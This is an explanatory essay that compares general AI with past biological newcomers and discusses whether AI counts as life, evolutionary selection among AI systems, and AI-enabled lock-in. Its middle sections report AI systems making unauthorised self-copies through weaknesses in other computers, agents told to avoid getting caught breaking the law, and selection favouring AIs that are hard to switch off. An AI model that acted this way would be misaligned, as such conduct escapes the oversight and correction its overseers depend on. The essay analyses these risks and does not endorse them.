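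According to *Artificial intelligence finds surprising patterns in Earth's biological mass extinctions* (2020), an account from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, the greatest disruptions included the five best-known mass extinctions, seven others, and fifteen "mass radiations", in which many new species appeared. Only two further events combined a mass extinction with a mass radiation. Many of the most remarkable expansions happened when life entered new surroundings, as when forests spread in the Carboniferous period.

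These results don't overturn the mammal case, since they allow for rare exceptions. A recovery that takes millions of years can also be hard to match with the extinction that made room for it. But the results show that a new group can rise without an old one dying out first. New species can disrupt the ecosystems they join, which Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues call "destructive creation". They also found that, on average, almost all the species living together at any one time are gone 19 million years later.

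General AI would be closer to destructive creation than to the rise of the mammals. Humanity would not have to disappear before AI systems could spread through computer networks, where no earlier form of life could live, and the changes they made there could affect everyone outside.

### The microbes that changed the air

Cyanobacteria are the most extreme case of newcomers changing the world for other organisms, and one of the oldest. These microbes use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. They probably appeared between 3.2 and 2.8 billion years ago, when the air contained almost no oxygen. According to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. Geologists can see the change in the rocks. For example, red layers coloured by oxidised iron appear on land, and grains of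 minerals that oxygen destroys disappear from river sands.

Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* gives the common view that it caused large-scale extinctions, but *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* describes the evidence for a mass extinction as scant. Microbes leave few fossils that could show which kinds died out, so scientists infer mass deaths mainly from oxygen's effect on unprotected cells.

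Some of the old microbes survived where oxygen could not reach them, and their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts. Complex cells later used oxygen to get much more energy from food, and large animals could not exist without it. The newcomers first made much of the world deadly to its existing inhabitants, but they left it able to support more life than before.

Selection did not prevent this harm. It favoured cyanobacteria because they could live on sunlight and water, regardless of what their waste would do hundreds of millions of years later. Many geologists think the oxygen also removed methane that had kept the planet warm, helping to cause a severe ice age. It is true that "a living world was left behind", but selection did not guarantee this. The fossil record, like the list of threatening inventions, could never include a case that ended everything.

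### Neanderthals and modern humans

None of the earlier cases depended on intelligence. Neanderthals were intelligent, and modern humans, a closely related group, replaced them. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* dates the start of the transition in Europe to about 47,000 years ago, as modern humans spread there. Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

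By the same paper's estimate, modern humans and Neanderthals also interbred about 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, probably in south-western Asia, with some later interbreeding in Europe. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture* describes evidence that genes also passed from early modern humans to Neanderthals more than 130,000 years ago, and perhaps as long as 300,000 years ago.

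The last Neanderthals seem to have received little or no DNA from the modern humans who arrived in their territory. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* examined ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. A recent modern human ancestor would have left long stretches of DNA, because each generation breaks such stretches into shorter ones. The longest stretch that might have come from modern humans was 0.41 centimorgans, a unit of distance along DNA, while recent mixing should have left several longer than 1 centimorgan. Ten individuals from one region can't represent all Neanderthals, but the result does not suggest that the two populations were steadily merging. *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* uses the term "leaky replacement" for the broader pattern, in which modern humans replaced older groups but kept a little of their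 DNA.

Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals died out. Modern humans may have competed with them for food, but climate, disease and small, inbred populations may also have contributed. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and nobody has shown that they were less intelligent.

Even a small advantage could have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. The 7,000 years between the two dates in Europe are about 250 generations of 28 years. If both groups began with equal numbers and modern humans grew by 2% more in each generation, they would end up outnumbering Neanderthals by $1.02^{250}$, or about 140, to one. This could happen without violence or a great difference in ability. The advantage could have come from better clothing or larger social networks, so the case shows that a rival can replace an intelligent species, but not that the rival has to be more intelligent.

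### What people did to large animals

The extinction of other large animals is better evidence that intelligent newcomers are dangerous. Hatfield and colleagues estimate that almost two-thirds of the largest land vertebrates were lost, and that humans have had major effects on biodiversity for roughly 130,000 years. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that extinctions followed soon after people arrived in Australia, the Americas and the islands of Polynesia. Some researchers attribute more of the losses to climate, but many of the animals in the Americas had survived similar climate changes before.

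Africa lost far fewer of its large animals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt. The post presents this as a hopeful sign that people could adapt to AI in the same way. African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to become wary of humans, though, and people may have only a few decades to adapt to AI. But people can learn within a lifetime and write laws, so they would not have to wait for evolution.

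### How AI compares

| Case | Cause | Speed | Kinship | What the newcomers took over | Could the old group shape the new one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-producing microbes | Their waste changed the air | Hundreds of millions of years | Fellow microbes | Most sunlit surroundings | No |
| Clams | Mass extinction, then hot seas | Sudden losses, then a lead that widened over 100 million years | Distant | Much of the seabed | No |
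| Dinosaurs | Mass extinction | Sudden, after about 30 million years together | Fairly close | The main roles for large land animals | No |
| Mammals | Asteroid | Sudden losses, then millions of years of expansion | Distant | Roles left by dinosaurs | Only by accident |
| Modern humans | Disputed | About 7,000 years in Europe | Very close | Land, food and a few genes | Only through interbreeding |
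| **General AI (forecast)** | People build it | Perhaps years or decades | No shared genes, but much shared culture | Machines, power supplies and human knowledge | Yes, at least at first |

Speed is one of the clearest differences. Globaia's *Biosphere Disruptors* divides great changes to life into two kinds. Some, such as asteroid strikes, are quick and leave life depleted for millions of years. Others, such as the spread of plants onto land, come from within the living world and take tens or hundreds of millions of years. All of those on its list eventually raised the planet's capacity to support life, though Globaia calls this a pattern, not a law.

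General AI would come from within, as plants did, but would arrive much faster. Humans are the only earlier example of a fast change from within. On Globaia's ranking, they have caused the second-fastest loss of life in the planet's history, after the asteroid. The ranking depends heavily on how long each event is assumed to have lasted, but it does not support the expectation that a fast change from within would be gentle.

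The effect of kinship is harder to judge, because close relatives often want the same things. Modern humans and Neanderthals hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. An AI trained on human writing would not necessarily treat people as family. But it would not want human food, so it might compete with people less than another human species would, as long as it did not need the land and energy that people use.

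### What an AI would not need

AI differs most from natural successors in what it depends on. The animals that replaced the dinosaurs had to eat plants or other animals. This did not protect any particular species, but no animal could wipe out all other life and survive. An AI would need electricity, materials and a way to get rid of heat, all of which machines could in principle get on a planet where nothing grew. Such a planet might even suit machines better, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal.

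Natural successors also have aims that are fairly easy to guess. Even before studying a newly discovered animal, a biologist can assume that it will find food, avoid danger and reproduce. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition would select among AIs as well, which could give them some similar drives. But their final aims might be strange, and an AI that ruled alone would face little competition.

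These are good reasons to think that a replacement by AI could go worse than any in the fossil record, but weaker reasons to think that it will, because they compare AI with newcomers that nobody designed.

### Designing a successor

Dinosaurs could not control how mammals evolved, and brachiopods could not stop clams from evolving. People can choose what to train an AI to do, test it before they release it, or decide not to build it. Carlsmith's joke that chimpanzees should be "careful about inventing humans" depends on this difference, because chimpanzees never had the choice.

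People have already changed the behaviour of other species on purpose. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes from a fur farm. By the sixth generation, some of the pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do. By the tenth, 18% of pups did. So a breeder can change how animals feel about people quite quickly by choosing which ones reproduce, without understanding how their brains work.

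AI developers also reward behaviour without fully understanding what produces it, and they can work much faster than a fox breeder. But Belyaev's foxes could not have known what he was looking for and pretended to be tame, and if a litter turned out badly, the foxes were still in cages. The makers of a superintelligence might lack both advantages. Being able to design a successor is a strong reason for hope only while the designers can detect and correct their mistakes.

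Design could also make some outcomes worse. Natural selection never gave any animal a reason to keep its rivals alive in misery, but an AI with a cruel or slightly wrong goal could have one. The outcome could therefore be better or worse than in any of the natural cases.

### Could unequal species live together?

Many unequal species live side by side, and some people think that humans and AI would too. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch among the herds. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but need them to pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but the swimmer usually moves away. People ignore plankton most of the time.

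On this view, greater ability does not make extermination more likely, because it also makes the alternatives easier. A superintelligence that wanted more energy might find it easier to build its own supply than to fight over existing power stations. It could also trade with people, whereas humans cannot trade with ants because they have no way to make an agreement with them.

The objection is right that being weaker does not mean being doomed, but a stronger species can destroy a weaker one through indifference. Loggers have destroyed many rainforest species without wanting to harm them, and an AI that covered farmland with solar panels could harm people without hating them. Counting peaceful relationships can also mislead, because the count includes vast numbers of plankton species, which don't live where people want to build cities. A better comparison is with species that needed the same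 things as people and got in their way.

The closest precedent is the other human species, all now extinct. A commenter on the *Paleontological study of extinctions* post argues that our ancestors displaced a dozen or so of them over several million years, and that an AI able to compete with us would probably do the same to us. The claim is too strong, because the three that the comment names, *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis*, died out long before our own species appeared. Older members of our lineage may have displaced some of them, but nobody knows.

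A narrower version of the reply is more convincing. When modern humans began to spread across the world, several other kinds of human were still alive, including Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east and the very small *Homo floresiensis* on Flores, in Indonesia. All of them disappeared within a few tens of thousands of years. They had survived earlier changes in climate, so the arrival of modern humans very probably contributed to their extinction. But three or four related cases are too few to give a probability for AI, whose needs would differ from those of humans.

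Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, quoted by AI Impacts, that he expected conflict if two species both wanted to be dominant, and that merging with AI was probably the best case for humanity. Neanderthals merged with modern humans to some extent, and some of their genes are still useful today. But no Neanderthal communities remain, so a merger could preserve something of the weaker side without preserving its way of life or its power to make decisions.

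## Whether AI systems meet the tests for life

Comparing AI with earlier newcomers assumes that AI resembles living things in the ways that matter. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, but they have several tests. Both AI and doorknobs pass Walker's test of ancestry, so the tests below concern what a system does.

### Three tests

NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Scientists advising the agency drafted it in the 1990s to guide the search for life on other planets. The definition applies to systems rather than individuals, so a sterile mule isn't a counterexample. "Self-sustaining" rules out things that work only while somebody outside keeps them going, though this is a matter of degree, since every animal needs other organisms for food.

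Another test is self-maintenance, which a mule passes by itself. A cell takes in material, replaces its worn-out proteins and repairs its membrane. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed this constant rebuilding as the defining feature of life.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions under which natural selection will occur. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must spread faster than others. Genes are not required, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Browsers differed from one another, developers built each version on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for better rivals. Microsoft eventually based its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Nobody thinks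 browsers are alive, so meeting Lewontin's conditions can't be enough for life.

### AI systems today

Taken literally, NASA's definition excludes all software, because software isn't chemical. The chemical requirement may only reflect that biologists have seen life on just one planet. The requirement that life be "self-sustaining" is a more serious obstacle, because language models depend on people to replace failed parts in data centres and on chips that very few factories can make.

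*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* states that life requires self-reproduction. Its author remembers a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author replied that this could not happen unless computers learned to replicate without human help and kept getting better at it.

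Present AI also fails the test of self-maintenance. A model is a file of numbers, which doesn't wear out as a body does, and people repair the machines that run it. *Self-Concern Across Scales* says that AI agents don't age or die, and that heritable mutation and fitness don't apply to them.

Hendrycks disagrees about heredity and fitness because he considers the whole population of models. Armies and advertisers want different systems, so models vary. Developers modify old models, train new ones on the output of old ones, or reuse the same data and designs, so later models resemble earlier ones. People copy some models widely and abandon others. AI therefore already meets Lewontin's conditions about as well as browsers do, although it relies on people to reproduce it.

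### An AI economy that built its own parts

If machines mined ore, made chips, ran power plants and built more of the robots that did this work, their economy would maintain itself much as a cell does. It would even do a great deal of chemistry, because refining silicon and smelting copper are chemical processes.

Whether it could evolve is less clear. John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on paper, with a builder that follows a blueprint, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, and a controller that coordinates them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that if a fourth part with some extra function is added to the machine and its blueprint, descendants can inherit changes to that part, because the machine can still reproduce. Random damage to the plans for the first three parts produces sterile offspring. In an AI economy, the factories would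 be the builder, and the fourth part could be whatever sets the machines' aims. An error in that part might not stop any factory from working, so later generations could inherit the altered aims.

Evolution needs a population. A single planet-wide economy that repaired itself forever but never reproduced would have no offspring for selection to act on. It would pass the self-maintenance test but fail the Darwinian part of NASA's test. Even an AI that did copy itself could prevent nearly all variation, because computers can check each copy against the original.

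| Test | AI systems today | AI economy that builds its own chips and power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | Partly, in its factories |
| Self-sustaining | No, people supply power, parts and repairs | Yes |
| Self-maintaining | No | Yes |
| Variation | Yes | Only if copies can differ |
| Inheritance | Yes, because developers reuse earlier work | Yes, if it makes copies |
| Differences in reproductive success | Yes, but people do the copying | Only if several lines compete |

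### Programs that copy themselves

Nobody has built such an economy, but researchers have built small digital worlds in which programs reproduce without anyone choosing among them. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Ray wrote one self-copying program, put it in a simulated computer and allowed mutations. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), its descendants competed for processor time and memory, and some became parasites or formed partnerships. The parasites, which Ray had not designed, had lost the instructions for copying themselves, so they used a neighbour's.

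Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying could start without such a program. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their programming language, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are commands. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string, ran it and split it back into two. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers gave the programs no goal and did not score the results.

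In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. Few of the self-copiers can have been there from the start, because they took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the researchers added a working self-copier by hand, it took over in that time in only 22% of runs, because half the time a self-copier is the second program in its pair, and its partner may destroy it before it can act.

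Whether self-copying programs appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they never appeared. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. Two of them have since helped to show, in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), that random changes work at least as well. The team built a detector that runs a program beside random partners for five generations and checks how many of its bytes survive. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Finding one among completely random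 strings took 29 million tries. That fell to 450,000 when about half the bytes in the random strings were commands, and to 94,000 after a small further adjustment.

Self-copiers still needed the soup to spread, because they can't take over without interacting with other programs. This result is more useful for thinking about AI, since accidents may produce self-copying software fairly easily, but it spreads only where it can write to other machines. Every program in the soup had full access to its partner, whereas passwords and owners restrict access to real computers.

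### Can AI models replicate on their own?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has tested models on separate abilities they would need to replicate themselves, including getting money and computing power, copying their own files and keeping the copy running. Models improved greatly on these tests between 2023 and 2025. But the institute ran the tests in simplified, controlled settings, and said the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

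A system would have to complete every step, so it could score well on each and still fail often overall. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. But with twenty independent attempts, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody noticed the early failures and blocked further attempts.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Identical copies of a model could do a great deal of damage, but they could not evolve by natural selection until some of them changed.

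### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks expects natural selection to act on AI long before any model can escape. He predicts that many AIs will exist, made by different developers and adapted to different jobs, and that they will meet Lewontin's conditions. In his scenario, companies and armies then delegate more and more to AI to keep up with their rivals, and after months without a serious mistake they stop checking its work because checking costs money.

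Some AIs are likely to spread more than others. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law, and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent deeply involved in a company's daily work is also harder to switch off than one that does a single task, so it is more likely to stay in use. AIs that merely seem useful may spread as well, since people reward answers they believe are right.

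Eventually AIs help design their successors, and human preferences matter less with each generation. Those generations could be very short. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. But Hendrycks also says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard the tractors that replaced farm workers were selfish too. His conclusion is much easier to establish for this mild kind of selfishness than for the deception and seizure of power that would make it frightening.

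His evidence from the history of AI is mixed too. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later preferred systems that learned for themselves and performed better, although nobody fully understood how they worked. This shows that competition can make people give up transparency, but not that the newer systems behave more selfishly.

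### People as breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that people decide which AIs get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Breeders can produce very docile animals, such as Belyaev's foxes, but the results depend on what the breeder wants. An essay on the website Human Progress explains that dogs that attack people seldom get to breed, and that people who wanted dogs to attack other animals bred those too. On this account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated.

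Hendrycks anticipated some of this. He accepts that people oversee AI development, but says they are under competitive pressure themselves. A careful developer that chooses honest, obedient systems may lose customers to a careless one. Dog breeders also compete, but they face less pressure because breeding gentle dogs is unlikely to bankrupt them, while a company could go bankrupt or a country could lose a war if its AI systems were too gentle.

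The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for Lewontin's conditions, helps to show what each side is claiming:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an agent leaves, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. A bar or an $\mathrm{E}$ means an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

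Suppose five of ten agents are hard to switch off ($z = 1$) and five are easy ($z = 0$). Each hard one leaves three copies and each easy one leaves one. The first term is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so the hard ones go from 50% of the population to 75%. If developers then retrain a third of the hard agents' copies to be easy to switch off, the second term is $-0.25$ and the share stays at 50%. Developers could also refuse to copy the hard ones. Competition therefore doesn't have to make the trait more common, but preventing that requires someone to notice the trait and correct it as fast as competition spreads it.

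Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people will always notice. Testers judge complex AI mostly by its behaviour, so they can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing it. With a billion uses a day, the disaster would happen about a thousand times a day.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked under the same limitation for thousands of years, though he accepts that this carries some risk. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a faulty model can be in use in millions of places, while a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it.

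Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That seems too strong. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained, some of whom had become attached to it. The model had not planned this, but its manner had helped keep it in use, as Hendrycks's argument predicts. OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT the following February, consistent with Boudry's argument.

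### Breeding and going feral

Both sides worry about AI that reproduces without human control. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three researchers want governments to restrict replication and change the conditions that reward deception. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they warn that evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

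Boudry thinks AI is much further from an ecosystem scenario than others suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that even developers who use evolutionary methods to improve models choose the benchmarks and control each round of copying. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because a few million generations of selection could make them very harmful.

A comment on Boudry's blog points out that computer viruses and worms have spread on their own since the 1980s without bringing down the internet. This is fair evidence that self-copying alone isn't enough for software to take over. But a worm can only use the methods its author gave it, perhaps with small variations, while a capable AI agent could look for new ones.

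### Could humans and AI become one unit?

Biologists use "major evolutionary transition" in two senses, and the difference matters for AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Language was a change of the first kind, since speakers still reproduced separately. The evolution of multicellular bodies was a change of the second kind. Selection began to act on whole bodies, and a liver cell's line of descent now ends when the animal dies.

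The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could form a unit in this stronger sense. They compare this to the merger that gave complex cells their mitochondria, as Agüera y Arcas does in *What Is Intelligence?* The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative but lists early signs of it, including people's growing dependence on AI.

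Dependence isn't enough to merge people and AI into a new unit. People and wheat depend on each other but reproduce separately. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that the parts of a new unit must share a reproductive fate. He also describes transitions in which a lineage produces the new part itself. That would fit AI better than a merger of two microbes, because people made AI.

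The spread of AI systems is not tied to human reproduction today. Mitochondria pass from a mother to her children in the egg, so they generally spread when she has healthy children. A child doesn't inherit its mother's chatbot, and a company can sell more subscriptions even if its customers have no children. The interests of humans and AI would be closer if, for example, each child received a modified copy of its parents' AI and the AI had no other way to spread.

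Even a true merger wouldn't end all conflict. In many plants, mitochondria are passed on only through the seed, not the pollen, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. This can help the mitochondria while depriving the rest of the plant of one of its two ways to have offspring.

Hochberg told heise online's *Research* that a transition of this sort would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". Earlier transitions often led to more complex and stable forms of organisation, such as insect societies, but their members also lost some autonomy. People might reasonably find that loss threatening.

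A single unit of selection also would not necessarily have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats how a system must be organised to be a single cognitive individual as a separate question.

Looser partnerships between people and AI may come first, and may be more dangerous than either partner alone. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical company that has a human owner but uses machines for all its operations and research. The owner could supply the desire to dominate that AI may lack.

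### What changes if AI is called life

Doctors treat viral infections without deciding whether viruses are alive. Viruses reproduce with variation, so they can evolve drug resistance. Similarly, if self-copying AIs varied and people tried to delete them, the ones that deletion missed would survive. This prediction depends on the AIs meeting Lewontin's conditions, whether or not they count as alive.

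Other predictions depend on whether AI is autonomous or still needs people to run its power stations. Boudry offers some reassurance from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, but this applies only while AI needs a host. A single autonomous superintelligence that never copied itself would fail Lewontin's conditions, which require reproduction, but could still take control.

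Calling AI "life" could lead people to expect it to have an animal's drives, such as hunger and fear of injury. Boudry argues that today's AI has no such drives, and that a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. Instrumental convergence gives a different reason to expect self-preservation, but it applies only to systems with goals, and a system could have goals without being alive.

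For regulators, knowing whether an AI system has particular properties of living things, such as the ability to evolve, is more useful than knowing whether it counts as alive. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that risk assessments should examine the whole system around a model for signs that it can evolve, with measurable thresholds for when controls should begin. A regulator could apply such thresholds without defining life.

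Calling an AI alive could still change how people behave. Hendrycks worries that some AIs will take on human traits that appeal to compassion, and that governments might then give them a right not to be switched off. People who believed an AI was alive would probably accept such a right more readily, even if the AI had failed every test for life.

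## Whether an end state made by AI could last

A bad outcome is an end state only if it lasts, so one that people can undo is a setback. For example, a government might regret giving AI systems a right not to be switched off, but the amount of harm would depend on whether the government could still withdraw the right.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of disaster by whether humanity could recover. A disease that killed 95% of people would be far worse than the Black Death, but if some groups had isolated themselves in time, their descendants could rebuild. Bostrom calls such a disaster, for the species as a whole, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that people should perhaps regard both kinds as unimaginably bad.

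Dictatorships are harder to classify, because a revolution could remain possible but never happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a stable world dictatorship as a huge loss even if its subjects kept a very small chance of overthrowing it. If that chance were 1% per century, the regime would have a 50% chance of surviving for about 6,900 years.

Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that they persist for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could cause it. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in if its long-run form was uncertain before some date and far fewer forms remain likely afterwards. This definition does not require change to be impossible, because a guard who has the key but would never use it holds a prisoner as securely as a guard without one. *What is lock-in* gives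 a narrower definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a single AI decision-maker at the top whose values never change.

### How an institution could last a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that general AI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not predict that anyone will do so.

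Their argument begins with how founders pass on what they want. We can't know what the Bible's writers would have thought of a dilemma created by modern technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An AI could spend years questioning an institution's founders about awkward cases, and the institution could then store the whole AI. Centuries later, officials could start up a fresh copy and ask it to rule on a new case. Because the AI would be stored digitally, they could also keep many copies and repair any that were damaged.

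The institution would also need officials to carry out these rulings. Human officials have their own families and ambitions, and they eventually die. AI officials would not age, and aligned ones would have no reason to change sides. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of alignment would be enough. The officials would need only human-level ability, and they could be slower and more expensive than other AIs if the institution could ban the others. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue either.

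AI officials would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their values. The institution could therefore reset them often to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start up several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and have them debate it. If some line of reasoning kept changing the copies' loyalties, the institution could forbid them to pursue it. At the extreme, it could stop all work on philosophy and technology.

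Rivals are the remaining threat. The argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. To stay dominant, it would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle empty parts of space.

Using AI to watch everybody would at first be unaffordable. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having a separate AI watch each of the world's eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much lighter surveillance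 would probably be enough.

### What copies can and cannot protect

Suppose an institution keeps several copies of the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a president may serve a third term. Each year, each copy has a 1% chance of damage that reverses the answer, independently of the others. At the end of the year, the institution takes the majority answer and corrects any copy that differs.

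With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of this is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 = 0.000298,$$

or about 1 in 3,400. Each further pair of copies makes a wrong majority much less likely.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance of at least one in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
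| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | Less than 1 in a million |

Real computer memory is far more reliable than this, and engineers have codes that use much less storage than whole copies do.

The yearly repair is essential. If nobody compared the copies for a century, each would have a 63% chance of being wrong, and a vote among fifteen would give the wrong answer about 86% of the time. Voting improves on a single copy only while each copy is more likely to be right than wrong.

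The calculation also fails if one cause can damage every copy. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty update or a hacker reverses all the records at once, the yearly risk stays above 1 in 1,000 however many copies there are, and the chance of getting through 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. Keeping copies in different countries protects them against earthquakes, but not against a faulty update that every site installs. Copying also doesn't correct errors in the original, so if the founders' AI misunderstood them, the institution would preserve that misunderstanding.

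If AI officials voted on decisions, a few random changes of mind wouldn't alter the outcome, but officials trained in the same way might all fall for the same bad argument.

### Why earlier arrangements ended or changed

Pharaohs ruled Egypt for most of three thousand years. That is among the longest runs of any form of government, but only 0.3% of a million years. About thirty dynasties held the throne before Persian, Macedonian and Roman armies took the country.

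Rulers' deaths have often brought new policies. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy within about two years of Mao's death. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in both countries. An AI ruler that never aged would remove this source of change. But ending ageing among human rulers might matter less. The paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

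When a ruler dies, a dispute over who should rule next can do more damage than the death. Rome had more than twenty emperors in the fifty years after 235, and most of them died violently. The Catholic Church had two rival popes from 1378, and later three, until a council settled the matter in 1417. An AI ruler would not need an heir, but it could face a similar dispute if it cared about its own power and made copies of itself, because each copy might want to be in charge.

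Outside rivals destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Rivals can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI would not remove this pressure from rivals unless a single institution or a firm agreement among the great powers covered the whole world.

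Many long-lived institutions survived by changing. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, but it once condemned lending money at interest and now has its own bank. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, with 27 amendments, one of which abolished the slavery that the original text had protected. Less adaptable constitutions tend to be short-lived. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years.

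These cases show that names and offices can last much longer than the values behind them. Judges and priests die, and their successors read the same text differently. A stored AI interpreter could prevent this, so AI might preserve values in a way that no earlier institution could. But the Church and the Constitution survived by adapting, and an institution that never adapted would have to rely on overwhelming force instead.

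### Competition, drift and distance

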